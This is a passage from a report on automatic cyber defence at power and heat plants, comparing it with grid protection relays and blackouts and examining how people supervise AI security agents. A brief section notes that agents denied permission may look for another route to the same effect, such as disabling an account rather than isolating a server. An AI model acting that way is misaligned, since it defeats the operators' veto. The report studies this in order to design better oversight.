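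The table can't show how common each mechanism is. The Hatch shutdown became public because nuclear operators have to report such events, and CrowdStrike's error became public because it brought airports to a halt. Operators are unlikely to tell a regulator about a quarantine that an engineer reversed after five minutes, or one that stopped an intruder without disruption. Public warnings can also arrive late. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) issued its alert on Triton on 21 December, more than four months after the August shutdown. Some false shutdowns are probably still recorded as mechanical faults, as the June shutdown was at first.

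These cases are therefore not enough to calculate a rate of false shutdowns or to determine whether automatic defence prevents more outages than it causes. Public accounts of security software wrongly isolating control equipment in a power plant are also hard to find. Such errors may be rare, but few plants have given software the authority to isolate equipment. To calculate a rate, companies would have to log every automatic action, including harmless and successful ones, and how long the software had been in service.

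### Why a false stop costs more in a plant

Isolating an office laptop by mistake might waste two hours of someone's work, or about $100. Unit 2 at Hatch can generate roughly 900 megawatts, so a 48-hour shutdown loses about 43,000 megawatt-hours. If replacement electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, the shutdown costs a little over $2 million, as much as isolating more than 20,000 laptops. But office mistakes are also expensive when they affect many computers at once. At $100 each, the 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike outage come to $850 million, and many of them were out of action for much longer than two hours.

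Much of a plant's loss from a shutdown comes from the time it takes to restart. After a reactor stops suddenly, xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel and can delay a restart for a day or so. A large steam turbine has thick metal parts that crack if they heat unevenly, so operators have to warm it slowly.

Stopping and starting also wears out the equipment. In 2012, engineers at Intertek APTECH estimated for a US government laboratory that one cold start of a large coal unit causes at least about $100 of wear per megawatt of capacity. For a 500-megawatt unit, that is at least about $50,000, excluding fuel and lost sales. The damage accumulates as metal fatigue, so an operator may not notice it until a tube leaks years later.

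A heat supplier has a little more time, because the hot water already in the pipes keeps buildings warm for some hours. In freezing weather, a longer stop can burst pipes in people's homes. A false trip at a plant that supplies both electricity and heat can therefore do much more harm in January than in May. A company could reasonably set a higher threshold for automatic action in winter.

A restart takes even longer when staff can't monitor the equipment remotely. They have to know the state of every valve before restarting a pump or a burner, and without remote readings someone has to check in person. Blount told Congress that Colonial's control systems were "not visible" during the recovery, so employees collected readings by hand along the line and reported them as they went. They drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline, and the company increased aerial surveillance. The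 known encryption was in the office systems, so Colonial had presumably taken its control systems offline itself as a precaution.

Restarting can also be dangerous. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery while workers were starting up a unit after maintenance. During a start-up, temperatures and levels change quickly, and people do by hand much of what the controls normally do. Every unnecessary shutdown adds another start-up, so a company that counts only lost production will set C, the cost of a wrong action, too low. C should also include effects outside the plant, since the sudden loss of a large plant can strain the rest of the grid.

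## Automatic grid protection as a precedent for acting without people

For more than a century, power companies have let automatic devices disconnect equipment without human approval. Most of these disconnections cause no more than a flicker of the lights. A few have contributed to some of the largest blackouts on record, usually because many devices acted at once, each for a reason that made sense locally. Cyber defence software with authority over many energy sites could fail in the same way.

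### How a protection relay works

Instrument transformers scale a power line's voltage and current down to levels that a protection relay can measure. The simplest relay opens the circuit breaker when the current stays above a limit for a set time. On long lines, engineers often use distance relays, which divide the voltage by the current to get the impedance. During a short circuit, the impedance is roughly proportional to the distance between the relay and the fault.

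If a line has an impedance of 30 ohms from end to end and normally carries 1,000 amps at 200,000 volts, the relay calculates an impedance of 200 ohms in normal operation. When a tree touches the line halfway along, the voltage drops sharply, the current rises sharply, and the calculated impedance falls to about 15 ohms. The relay compares this with zones that engineers have set in advance. The values below are typical.

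| Zone | Trips if impedance is below | Delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 ohms | None | Faults on the first 80% of the line |
| 2 | 36 ohms | About 0.4 seconds | Faults on the rest of the line and just beyond it |
| 3 | 90 ohms | About 1 second | Backup if the relays on neighbouring lines fail |

Time delays make sure that the relay nearest the fault acts first and that more distant relays act only if it fails. This keeps the disconnected area small.

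No person could decide to isolate a grid fault in time. A fault current ten times the normal current heats a conductor a hundred times as fast. The fault also lowers the voltage, so nearby generators can't deliver their power. Their turbines keep driving them, so they speed up and can fall out of step with the rest of the grid within a few tenths of a second.

### Dependability and security

A relay can fail to trip during a fault, or it can trip when there is no fault. Engineers call the ability to avoid the first error dependability and the ability to avoid the second security, which here has nothing to do with intruders. Improving one of these abilities usually worsens the other. Real relays miss far fewer than 1% of faults and trip needlessly in far fewer than 1% of harmless disturbances.

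| Arrangement | Faults missed | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Two relays, both must agree | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

On high-voltage lines, engineers have traditionally favoured dependability. They can do this because of the N-1 criterion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains this as operating the grid so that it stays reliable after losing a key generator or transmission facility. One needless trip therefore does little harm, so C in the threshold rule is small and weaker evidence is enough to justify acting. The criterion offers much less protection when one cause trips dozens of devices.

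### Overloads that relays treated as faults in 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, several power lines near Cleveland, Ohio, touched untrimmed trees. Relays correctly disconnected the lines, so the remaining ones had to carry more current. The local utility's alarm software had failed, and its operators did not realise how weak their grid had become. At 16:05:57 another line, Sammis-Star, tripped. According to the investigation report *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the cascade that followed would have been "difficult or impossible to stop" with the protection and controls then installed.

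Sammis-Star tripped without a fault. The same could happen on the example line above if the load rose to 2,200 amps and the voltage sagged to 180,000 volts, because the relay would calculate about 82 ohms, which is inside zone 3. Real relays also use the phase angle between voltage and current, which makes this mistake less likely. Layton, in a training course for engineers, explains that many key lines tripped in this way over the next five minutes, and that the blackout spread faster because they tripped so quickly.

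The lines could have carried the overload for longer. One line in the area had lasted about 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. Investigators thought slower tripping might have given operators 15 minutes to an hour to recognise the problem and deliberately cut off some customers in Ohio. Instead, the main cascade was over by 16:13. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) puts the affected demand at 61,800 MW and the number of people affected at 50 million. Some areas had no power for two days.

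American grid reliability rules became mandatory in 2007, with fines for violations. One rule now generally requires relays on important lines to tolerate loads of up to 150% of the line's emergency rating. Relays still act without people, but engineers have to show that heavy loads won't trigger them the way a fault would.

### Solar plants in the Blue Cut Fire

On 16 August 2016, smoke and heat from a wildfire in southern California caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. Relays cleared all of them normally. The worst fault, at 11:45, lasted about 42 milliseconds. The grid then lost 1,178 MW of solar generation, although no solar plant had lost its connection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's grid reliability rules, explains the loss in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report*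 (2017).

Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters with their own protective settings. About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that were set to trip within 10 milliseconds if the frequency fell to 57 Hz. The fault distorted the voltage waveform, which made the inverters calculate a falsely low frequency. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The inverters acted on less than one full cycle of the waveform, which takes almost 17 milliseconds at 60 Hz.

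The setting came from many manufacturers misreading a NERC rule as requiring generators to trip immediately at 57 Hz, when it only allowed them to. About 450 MW more generation stopped briefly because the voltage was low, and restoring that output took about two minutes.

Manufacturers proposed a short delay before an inverter trips on frequency, to give the distortion time to pass. NERC also recommended that inverters that pause during low voltage start restoring their output within five seconds. These changes did not end the problem, because other bad settings remained. NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* covers two more losses after normally cleared faults, and pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022) mentions further losses in 2021 that involved more than 100 large solar plants.

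### Data centres in Virginia

Eight years after Blue Cut, electricity users' equipment also disconnected from the grid automatically after line faults. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia at about 7:00 p.m. on 10 July 2024. Most line faults are temporary, so utilities often set breakers to close again automatically. This fault was permanent, and three reclosing attempts from each end of the line produced six faults in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each fault within 42 to 66 milliseconds.

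Data centres have batteries and diesel generators to protect their computers from voltage dips. Many also count the dips, and a typical rule moves the whole site to backup power after three in one minute and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres. The sudden drop in demand raised frequency and voltage, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage.

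The reclosing sequence and the counting rule each worked well for their owners. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer working on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that "no individual setting was wrong". Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody had coordinated them with the utilities' reclosing practice.

NERC responded with a series of warnings. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. The draft in NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) lists seven "Essential Actions" for utilities and grid operators:

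1. Collect detailed models of data centres and their protective settings.
2. Study at least once a year how much of this demand the grid can safely carry and lose.
3. Repeat the relevant studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or changes its use.
4. Test each site before it goes into service.
5. Make sure that normally cleared faults don't cut off supply to data centres, and work with their owners to keep them connected.
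6. Install recorders that capture how the sites behave during faults.
7. Set up direct communication between control rooms and data centres.

*NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) explains that recipients of NERC's alert had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for doing nothing. The alert did not directly bind data centres, which were not yet subject to NERC's standards.

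Before that deadline, the problem recurred on a larger scale. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a line fault on 22 July 2026 caused data centres drawing 2,970 MW to disconnect. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, with no significant impact on the grid's reliability.

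NERC's first binding standards for computing sites passed their final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026). PJM does not expect NERC's ride-through requirements, which oblige equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance, until 2027, so it has asked the federal regulator to approve its own. Under PJM's proposal, new sites of 50 MW or more would have to comply from January 2027, and existing ones would get a year (PJM, 2026).

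### The Iberian blackout

The grid in Virginia had enough margin to absorb the second wave, but in Spain, on 28 April 2025, a similar feedback through rising voltage ended in a complete blackout. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes the main steps.

| Time | What disconnected |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation near Granada |
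| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France |

Power plants can hold down a grid's voltage by absorbing reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. When the first generators tripped because of high voltage, they stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more of them. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 2,500 MW of generation, including smaller losses, was lost in about 78 seconds. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of customer demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all of the load in both countries. Restoration took up to 16 hours.

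Disconnecting at high voltage protects a generator's equipment, but many of these plants disconnected too readily. The panel found that some were set to trip below the required voltage limits, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the rules. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, and some generators were allowed to disconnect at that level.

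Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed but could not help, because it is meant to correct a shortage of generation and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage.

The disaster also shows what can happen when a fast task depends on people. Operators in Spain switched shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to reconnect the rest.

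In its voluntary recommendations, the panel therefore called for automatic control of the reactors, along with checks on generators' protective settings and a stricter voltage limit of 420 kilovolts. It also called for renewable plants to respond directly to voltage, which a Spanish rule change in June 2025 had already begun to allow.

### One faulty rule at 40 sites

A security vendor might supply the same defensive software to 40 power plants, each producing 50 MW. If a new rule wrongly flagged a routine software update as an attack, and the software disconnected every plant at once, the grid would lose 2,000 MW.

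Great Britain's planning standard requires the grid to withstand a sudden loss of up to 1,800 MW of generation. Continental Europe's operators jointly plan for a loss of 3,000 MW. The loss caused by the faulty rule would exceed the British limit and equal two-thirds of the continental one.

How quickly the frequency falls depends on the kinetic energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. If that energy is E, the normal frequency is f and the lost power is P, then before any reserves respond:

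fall in frequency per second = P × f / (2 × E)

When little conventional plant is running, E in Great Britain might be 120,000 megawatt-seconds. Normal frequency is 50 Hz, and automatic load shedding starts at 48.8 Hz.

| | One site | 40 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | 50 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Share of Great Britain's planned maximum | 3% | 111% |
| Share of continental Europe's planned maximum | 2% | 67% |
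| Initial fall in frequency in Great Britain | 0.01 Hz per second | 0.42 Hz per second |
| Time until load shedding, if no reserves responded | About 2 minutes | About 3 seconds |

Batteries and other fast reserves respond within about a second, so losing 2,000 MW would not necessarily cut anyone off, but avoiding it would depend on luck. On 9 August 2019, Great Britain lost almost 1,900 MW of generation within a minute and a half while holding reserves for about 1,000 MW, and automatic load shedding disconnected about a million customers.

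Losing one 50 MW site would affect the grid no more than ordinary fluctuations in demand. The owner would lose some income, and any customers who depend on the plant for heat might get cold. An engineer assessing that site alone would be right to call a false shutdown tolerable for the grid, and 40 engineers could each correctly conclude the same about their own 50 MW site. But a single fault could shut down all 40 sites at once, much as faulty security updates have caused outages at single companies. Because the sites supply the same grid, it would lose 2,000 MW.

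A loss below the planned maximum can also be unsafe. The three large trips in Spain added up to about 2,000 MW, well under continental Europe's planned maximum of 3,000 MW, but the grid still collapsed because the trips raised the voltage in an area already close to its limit. The risk therefore depends on where the 40 sites are as well as how much they produce. If the software cut only the plants' data links, the plants could keep generating, as the Polish wind and solar farms did.

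To prevent this, a limit on disconnections has to apply across companies. The vendor could make the software at each site check a shared counter before tripping equipment, and allow, say, five sites to trip in any ten minutes. That would limit the loss to 250 MW while someone checked the rule. But the counter would need its own protection, because an intruder who controlled it could block or allow every defensive action.

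### What cyber defence can borrow

The most useful practice to copy from grid protection is testing settings before they take effect. Engineers inject artificial fault currents into a relay and check whether it trips. A company can similarly test defensive software by replaying recorded network traffic from storms, repairs and software updates, and counting how often the software would have disconnected something.

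Coordination would have prevented most of the harm in Virginia. It requires someone to know what neighbouring automatic systems will do and in what order. Coordination also matters inside a single plant, as the Hatch shutdown showed when missing readings tripped a reactor. The grid operator also needs to know which sites run the same rules, as NERC now wants to know data centres' settings.

The Blue Cut incident supports adding short delays. The inverters would have measured the frequency correctly if they had waited a few more cycles, and waiting would have done almost no harm. Defensive software could likewise wait a few seconds for a second reading before it disconnects a plant, unless an attacker's script is already opening breakers.

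Ride-through rules may transfer best to cyber defence. A company could list disturbances during which its software must leave equipment connected, such as a lost data feed lasting under ten minutes or a burst of commands after a storm. It could also borrow from automatic reclosing by making blocks temporary and renewing them only if the suspicious activity resumes. However, an intruder can wait for a block to expire, so temporary blocks suit remote sessions better than stolen administrator accounts.

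This took the electricity industry a long time. In the two years between the first large data-centre loss in Virginia and a much bigger one, NERC published a review and two alerts. Vendors would have to learn much faster, because they change their detection rules far more often than utilities change relay settings.

### Where the comparison fails

An overcurrent relay measures the current that damages the line, so a correct reading of excessive current is enough to justify disconnecting it. Security software usually measures only a sign of danger, such as a login at an unusual hour, and most unusual logins are harmless.

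Some cyber defences are more like relays than others. The decoy files at the Polish heat and power plant, for instance, detected the destruction of data directly, and a device that holds an unusual series of breaker commands acts on something close to the physical harm. The record of grid protection is better evidence for these defences than for software that infers an attack from many weak clues.

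The larger difference is that faults follow known physics. Before installing a relay, an engineer can calculate the current that a short circuit at any point on the line would produce. An intruder, however, can study the defence software's settings and stay just below the thresholds that trigger a response, or imitate an attack to make the software disconnect healthy equipment.

Storms can cause many faults in one region, but equipment in distant places seldom fails in the same second by chance, so planning for the loss of one large component works well. An attacker, however, can deliberately time failures in distant places to coincide. A long record of relays handling accidental faults is therefore weak evidence of how defensive software will perform against someone trying to defeat it.

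### Keeping supply running with the data links cut

Cutting a site's data links is much safer if the site can run without them. Many controls already work locally. Most large generators have a governor, which measures the frequency at the plant and adjusts the output without instructions from a control room. A typical setting, called 4% droop, changes the output by 100% of capacity for a 4% change in frequency. If the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz from 50 Hz, which is 0.4%, a 500 MW generator with spare capacity adds about 50 MW. Thousands of machines can share a shortage because they all measure the same frequency.

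In heat networks, too, a local controller can set the temperature of the outgoing water according to the weather, and valves in each building regulate how much heat the building takes. If the communication links are down, operators can't see leaks or balance several plants efficiently, but homes should stay warm for hours or days if the local equipment works.

Local control needs no data link, but it can still make things worse if it follows a bad rule. The renewable plants in Spain mostly kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. When their output dropped, they absorbed less reactive power, just as the grid needed more of it absorbed.

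In islanding, a town or factory disconnects from the main grid and runs on its own generation. If a town with a 60 MW plant and 80 MW of demand separates, it is immediately 20 MW short, and automatic equipment has to cut off about a quarter of the demand within seconds or the frequency will collapse. At least one generator or battery must also be able to set the island's frequency by itself, which many solar inverters cannot do. To reconnect, operators have to match the island's voltage, frequency and phase to the grid's before closing the breaker.

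Islands that form by accident often fail. During the 2003 blackout, the Cleveland area separated and automatic load shedding cut off about 1,750 MW, too little to stop the frequency from falling. In Spain, several attempts to restart regions from their own plants failed. POWER Magazine reports that solar generation outside the operators' control made the islands unstable, and that voice links to power plants and local network companies broke down. The expert panel wants realistic tests of restarting and island operation every three years, and at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't depend on public networks.

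An energy company considering automatic isolation could first disconnect one site's data links on a mild day, with staff standing by, and measure how long the site runs properly. If the site runs for three days, software can cut its links on fairly weak evidence of an attack, but a site that lasts only ten minutes needs the links to operate, so isolating it amounts to a slow shutdown.

Fallbacks need coordination as well. The data centres in Virginia switched to backup power as their owners intended, and the switch disturbed the grid. If 40 factories that each draw 50 MW from the grid switch to their own generators at once, the grid has 2,000 MW too much generation, even though every factory still has power.

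## Whether people can supervise a machine that acts first

A person who must approve or can cancel a defensive action protects a plant only if they notice when the software is wrong. Experiments suggest that even professionals often miss its mistakes, especially when it has wrongly concluded that nothing is happening.

### Analysts who could see the AI's verdict

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes an experiment in which 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent on each email, a short explanation, and a notice that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. The remaining 59 got the emails in an order set by the agent, without knowing that AI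 was involved. Pay depended partly on speed and accuracy, and malicious emails were worth four times as many points as harmless ones.

The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two false verdicts in every queue. One marked a harmless email "malicious", and the other marked a malicious email "not malicious". The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdicts.

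| Agent's verdict | Analyst's response | Saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Judged it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Not malicious, correct | Judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, wrong | Judged it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as the control group. The two groups' error rates on false alarms differed by only six percentage points, which could be chance, and analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails. Bono concludes that they did not simply accept the "malicious" verdicts. That seems fair, but the control group also misjudged about half of the false-alarm emails. If each false alarm had been a request to isolate a machine, a human reviewer would have stopped fewer than half of the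 needless isolations.

With the same costs as in the earlier example, a reviewer this fallible also lowers the threshold for acting at once, from 20% with a perfect reviewer to about 7% with one who approves 54% of unnecessary actions and dismisses 12% of real attacks. A dispatcher who knows the plant may well do better than an analyst judging a stranger's email, and people in the Swedish experiment handled false alarms far better than the software did. But a company that requires human approval because it expects people to be careful should check whether its own reviewers are.

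Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%. Bono also calculated that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent, but most of this gain comes from assuming that they would skip every email the agent had cleared. Bono recommends skipping these emails because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. In a control network, where an intruder may stay for months, it would be safer to have analysts judge a sample of the cleared cases without seeing the agent's verdict.

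### Who follows bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A screen that lets a dispatcher approve an isolation with one click but requires a written reason to refuse it would therefore encourage approval.

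The size of the bias depends on who does the checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Where experts did work resembling their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

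Expertise probably helps, but nearly half of Bono's analysts missed the attack that the agent had cleared, even though they were professionals doing a familiar kind of work for performance-related pay.

### How approval becomes a formality

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security staff at 17 organisations about language models in their work. The participants rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks, ahead of invented facts and leaked data. One manager explained that people use a tool every day and it works, so at some point they skip a review, and then they "skip it again and again". A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output. They blamed time pressure and fatigue, among other things, and said that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

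A majority also thought that models should lean towards false positives, because a person would make the final check. This makes sense for software that only raises alarms, but it is poor advice for software that acts on its own, and not much better if the person checking approves half of the software's mistakes.

Growing trust in an AI system can be hard to distinguish from growing carelessness. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study of over a year in one security operations centre, where the researchers built an AI companion that analysts used during the last four months. The analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that analysts at first verified every suggestion by hand and later intervened only when necessary. Both papers attribute the change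 to trust, which may be right, but neither result shows how many errors the analysts let through. The high reuse rate could come from excellent output or from tired reviewers.

Software developers already approve agents' actions all day, and some of those interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) clicked through familiar prompts and skipped reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A security tool could easily repeat that mistake by asking a dispatcher to isolate a numerical network address without explaining that the control room would lose its readings from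 a particular substation.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. In an invented example, software proposes 300 actions in a shift, and one of them is harmful. If the software sends a person only the five actions it rates riskiest, there might be a 90% chance that the harmful one is among them, and a rested reviewer might catch it 90% of the time, so the overall chance of stopping it is 81%. If the software sends all 300, the harmful action always reaches the reviewer, but someone who has been approving actions all night might catch it only 30% of the time. Reviewing everything is safer in this example only if the reviewer catches the harmful action more than 81% of the time.

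An intruder could exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also cites more encouraging data from Anthropic showing that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupted them more often. People may therefore supervise differently as they gain experience, rather than simply supervising less.

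A company can test which of these is happening. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests measuring whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether complicated actions take no longer to review than simple ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. The count would give the error rates that the threshold rule needs, though a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a night shift approved 10 of 20 planted errors, its true error rate could be from about 27% to 73%.

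*Risks and Controls* also proposes a maximum workload per reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or call in more reviewers. During an attack, slowing down may be what the intruder wants, so the company has to decide beforehand which requests can wait.

### When a veto comes too late

Approval and a veto differ most when nobody responds. Software that needs approval then does nothing, while software subject only to a veto goes ahead. Staff are likely not to respond at three in the morning, so a company should choose between the two partly by deciding whether it would rather the software wrongly did nothing or wrongly acted while everyone is busy or asleep.

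A veto after the fact works only if someone can notice the action, understand it and reverse it before it does harm. It does not work for tripping a steam turbine, but it can work when software wrongly cuts a substation's data link. If a dispatcher takes two minutes to notice, five more to work out what happened and one to restore the link, the control room loses the substation's readings for eight minutes, which most substations can tolerate.

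A countdown can give people a chance to object before the software acts. The software announces an isolation and carries it out after, say, five minutes unless somebody cancels it. An intruder who is still exploring the network gains little from five minutes, but a self-spreading wiper could finish in that time. The countdown provides no real supervision if nobody is watching, so a company should measure how often staff respond before it expires.

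Refusing an action may not prevent its effect when the software chooses its own methods. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents, by design, look for another route when a user denies them permission. An agent forbidden to isolate a server could disable the account the server runs under, with much the same result. A dispatcher's veto should therefore cover any action that would cause the loss of the server, not just the command to isolate it.

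Supervisors can also lose track of what the software is doing. In the spring 2025 incident, analysts mistook Microsoft Defender's defensive actions for a spreading attack. CISA and its partner agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems with it can escalate before operators notice them. They add that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

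Handing control back to people in an emergency depends on those skills. Stewart and colleagues recommend that AI on the grid revert to human operators or simple rules when its confidence is low, and compare this to an autopilot returning control to the pilots. That kind of handover failed in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misunderstood the situation, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI. For an energy company, that would include running a substation or boiler by hand.

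### What companies let software do

We found no survey that reports separately on what energy companies let software do on its own, and vendors paid for the closest ones. Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 people across industries for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). In that survey, 14% of security professionals said AI in their operations centre could take some remedial actions on its own, and 70% said it needed approval. Although 89% said they could see the reasoning behind AI outputs well, 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until explanations improved.

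Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports that 32% of organisations allow automated remediation without human approval, based on a survey by Kai, another security vendor. Kai surveyed 500 security chiefs, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds*. The comparable share among security chiefs in Darktrace's survey was 18%. Differences between the questions probably explain part of the gap, because much of Kai's survey concerned software vulnerabilities, where remediation often means installing a patch rather than cutting off a machine.

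Industrial companies have not gone as far. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a Takepoint Research survey that Nozomi and another vendor, BlastWave, sponsored. The announcement does not give the sample size. Only 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production for OT security, and 16.2% were testing it. Just 11.9% had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. A company needs such a map to decide sensibly which actions require approval.

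Grid control rooms have also been cautious in adopting other kinds of AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision tools in a transmission control room. The tool offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded parts of the grid, and the operators make every decision.

Experience with security AI gives some reason for this caution. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports that 63% of practitioners in a SANS survey had seen significant AI shortcomings in detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier. Active use rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, so the increase in reported shortcomings may reflect wider use rather than worse tools.

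### What the authorities ask

CISA advises limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, but does not ban it outright. For AI that updates control logic, the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends using safety limits and readings from other sensors as points at which a person steps in. It strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It also recommends that operators set performance thresholds below which the plant reverts to systems without AI.

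The agencies also want operators to know how false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. If a vendor's system raises only two false alarms a month, a site that suffers one real attack every five years will still see about 120 false alarms for each real one.

The guidance is voluntary. Its contributors included BP and several companies that sell security products, such as Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. The vendors' involvement is a reason to be sceptical of the guidance's praise of AI, but less so of its advice to keep a person in the loop, which does little to help them sell autonomous products.

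Binding rules barely address whether software may act alone. NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards for the North American grid set stricter requirements for more important control systems. Operators of those systems must counter malicious code, have an incident plan that assigns roles, and be able to cut off a supplier's active remote session. A newer standard, which the federal regulator approved in 2025 and which takes effect in stages from 2028, requires monitoring inside control networks and a method for evaluating unusual activity. None of these provisions requires a person to approve each defensive action. Stewart and colleagues consider the existing grid standards not fully equipped for the risks specific to AI.

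The EU's NIS2 directive covers electricity, gas and district heating, and member states apply it through national law. Companies must take proportionate security measures, including plans for handling incidents and keeping services running. Their management must approve and oversee these measures, and can be liable for breaches. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it, so a company could also have to report a severe outage that its defensive software caused by mistake.

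Under the EU AI Act, people must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems, and the design of these systems must help people stay aware of automation bias. The high-risk category includes AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas or heating, but a recital (part of the Act's explanatory introduction) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that only blocks intruders would therefore normally be exempt from these duties.

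It is unclear how far the exclusion extends. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a recital can guide the reading of an article but not override it. Software that can shut down a heating plant in January might therefore fit the definition, even if its vendor markets it purely as a security product. A product that combines intrusion detection with process safety would be even less likely to qualify for the exclusion. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

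### Setting the limits beforehand

Yazdinejad and colleagues think that rules built around approving each action as it happens don't address the main problem, which is that safe operation sometimes requires a response before anyone can judge or authorise it. They call this a "governance latency gap". Their example of isolating a substation within milliseconds is weak, but floods and self-spreading wipers do leave too little time for approval. People should therefore use their authority earlier, by deciding what the software may do. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles.

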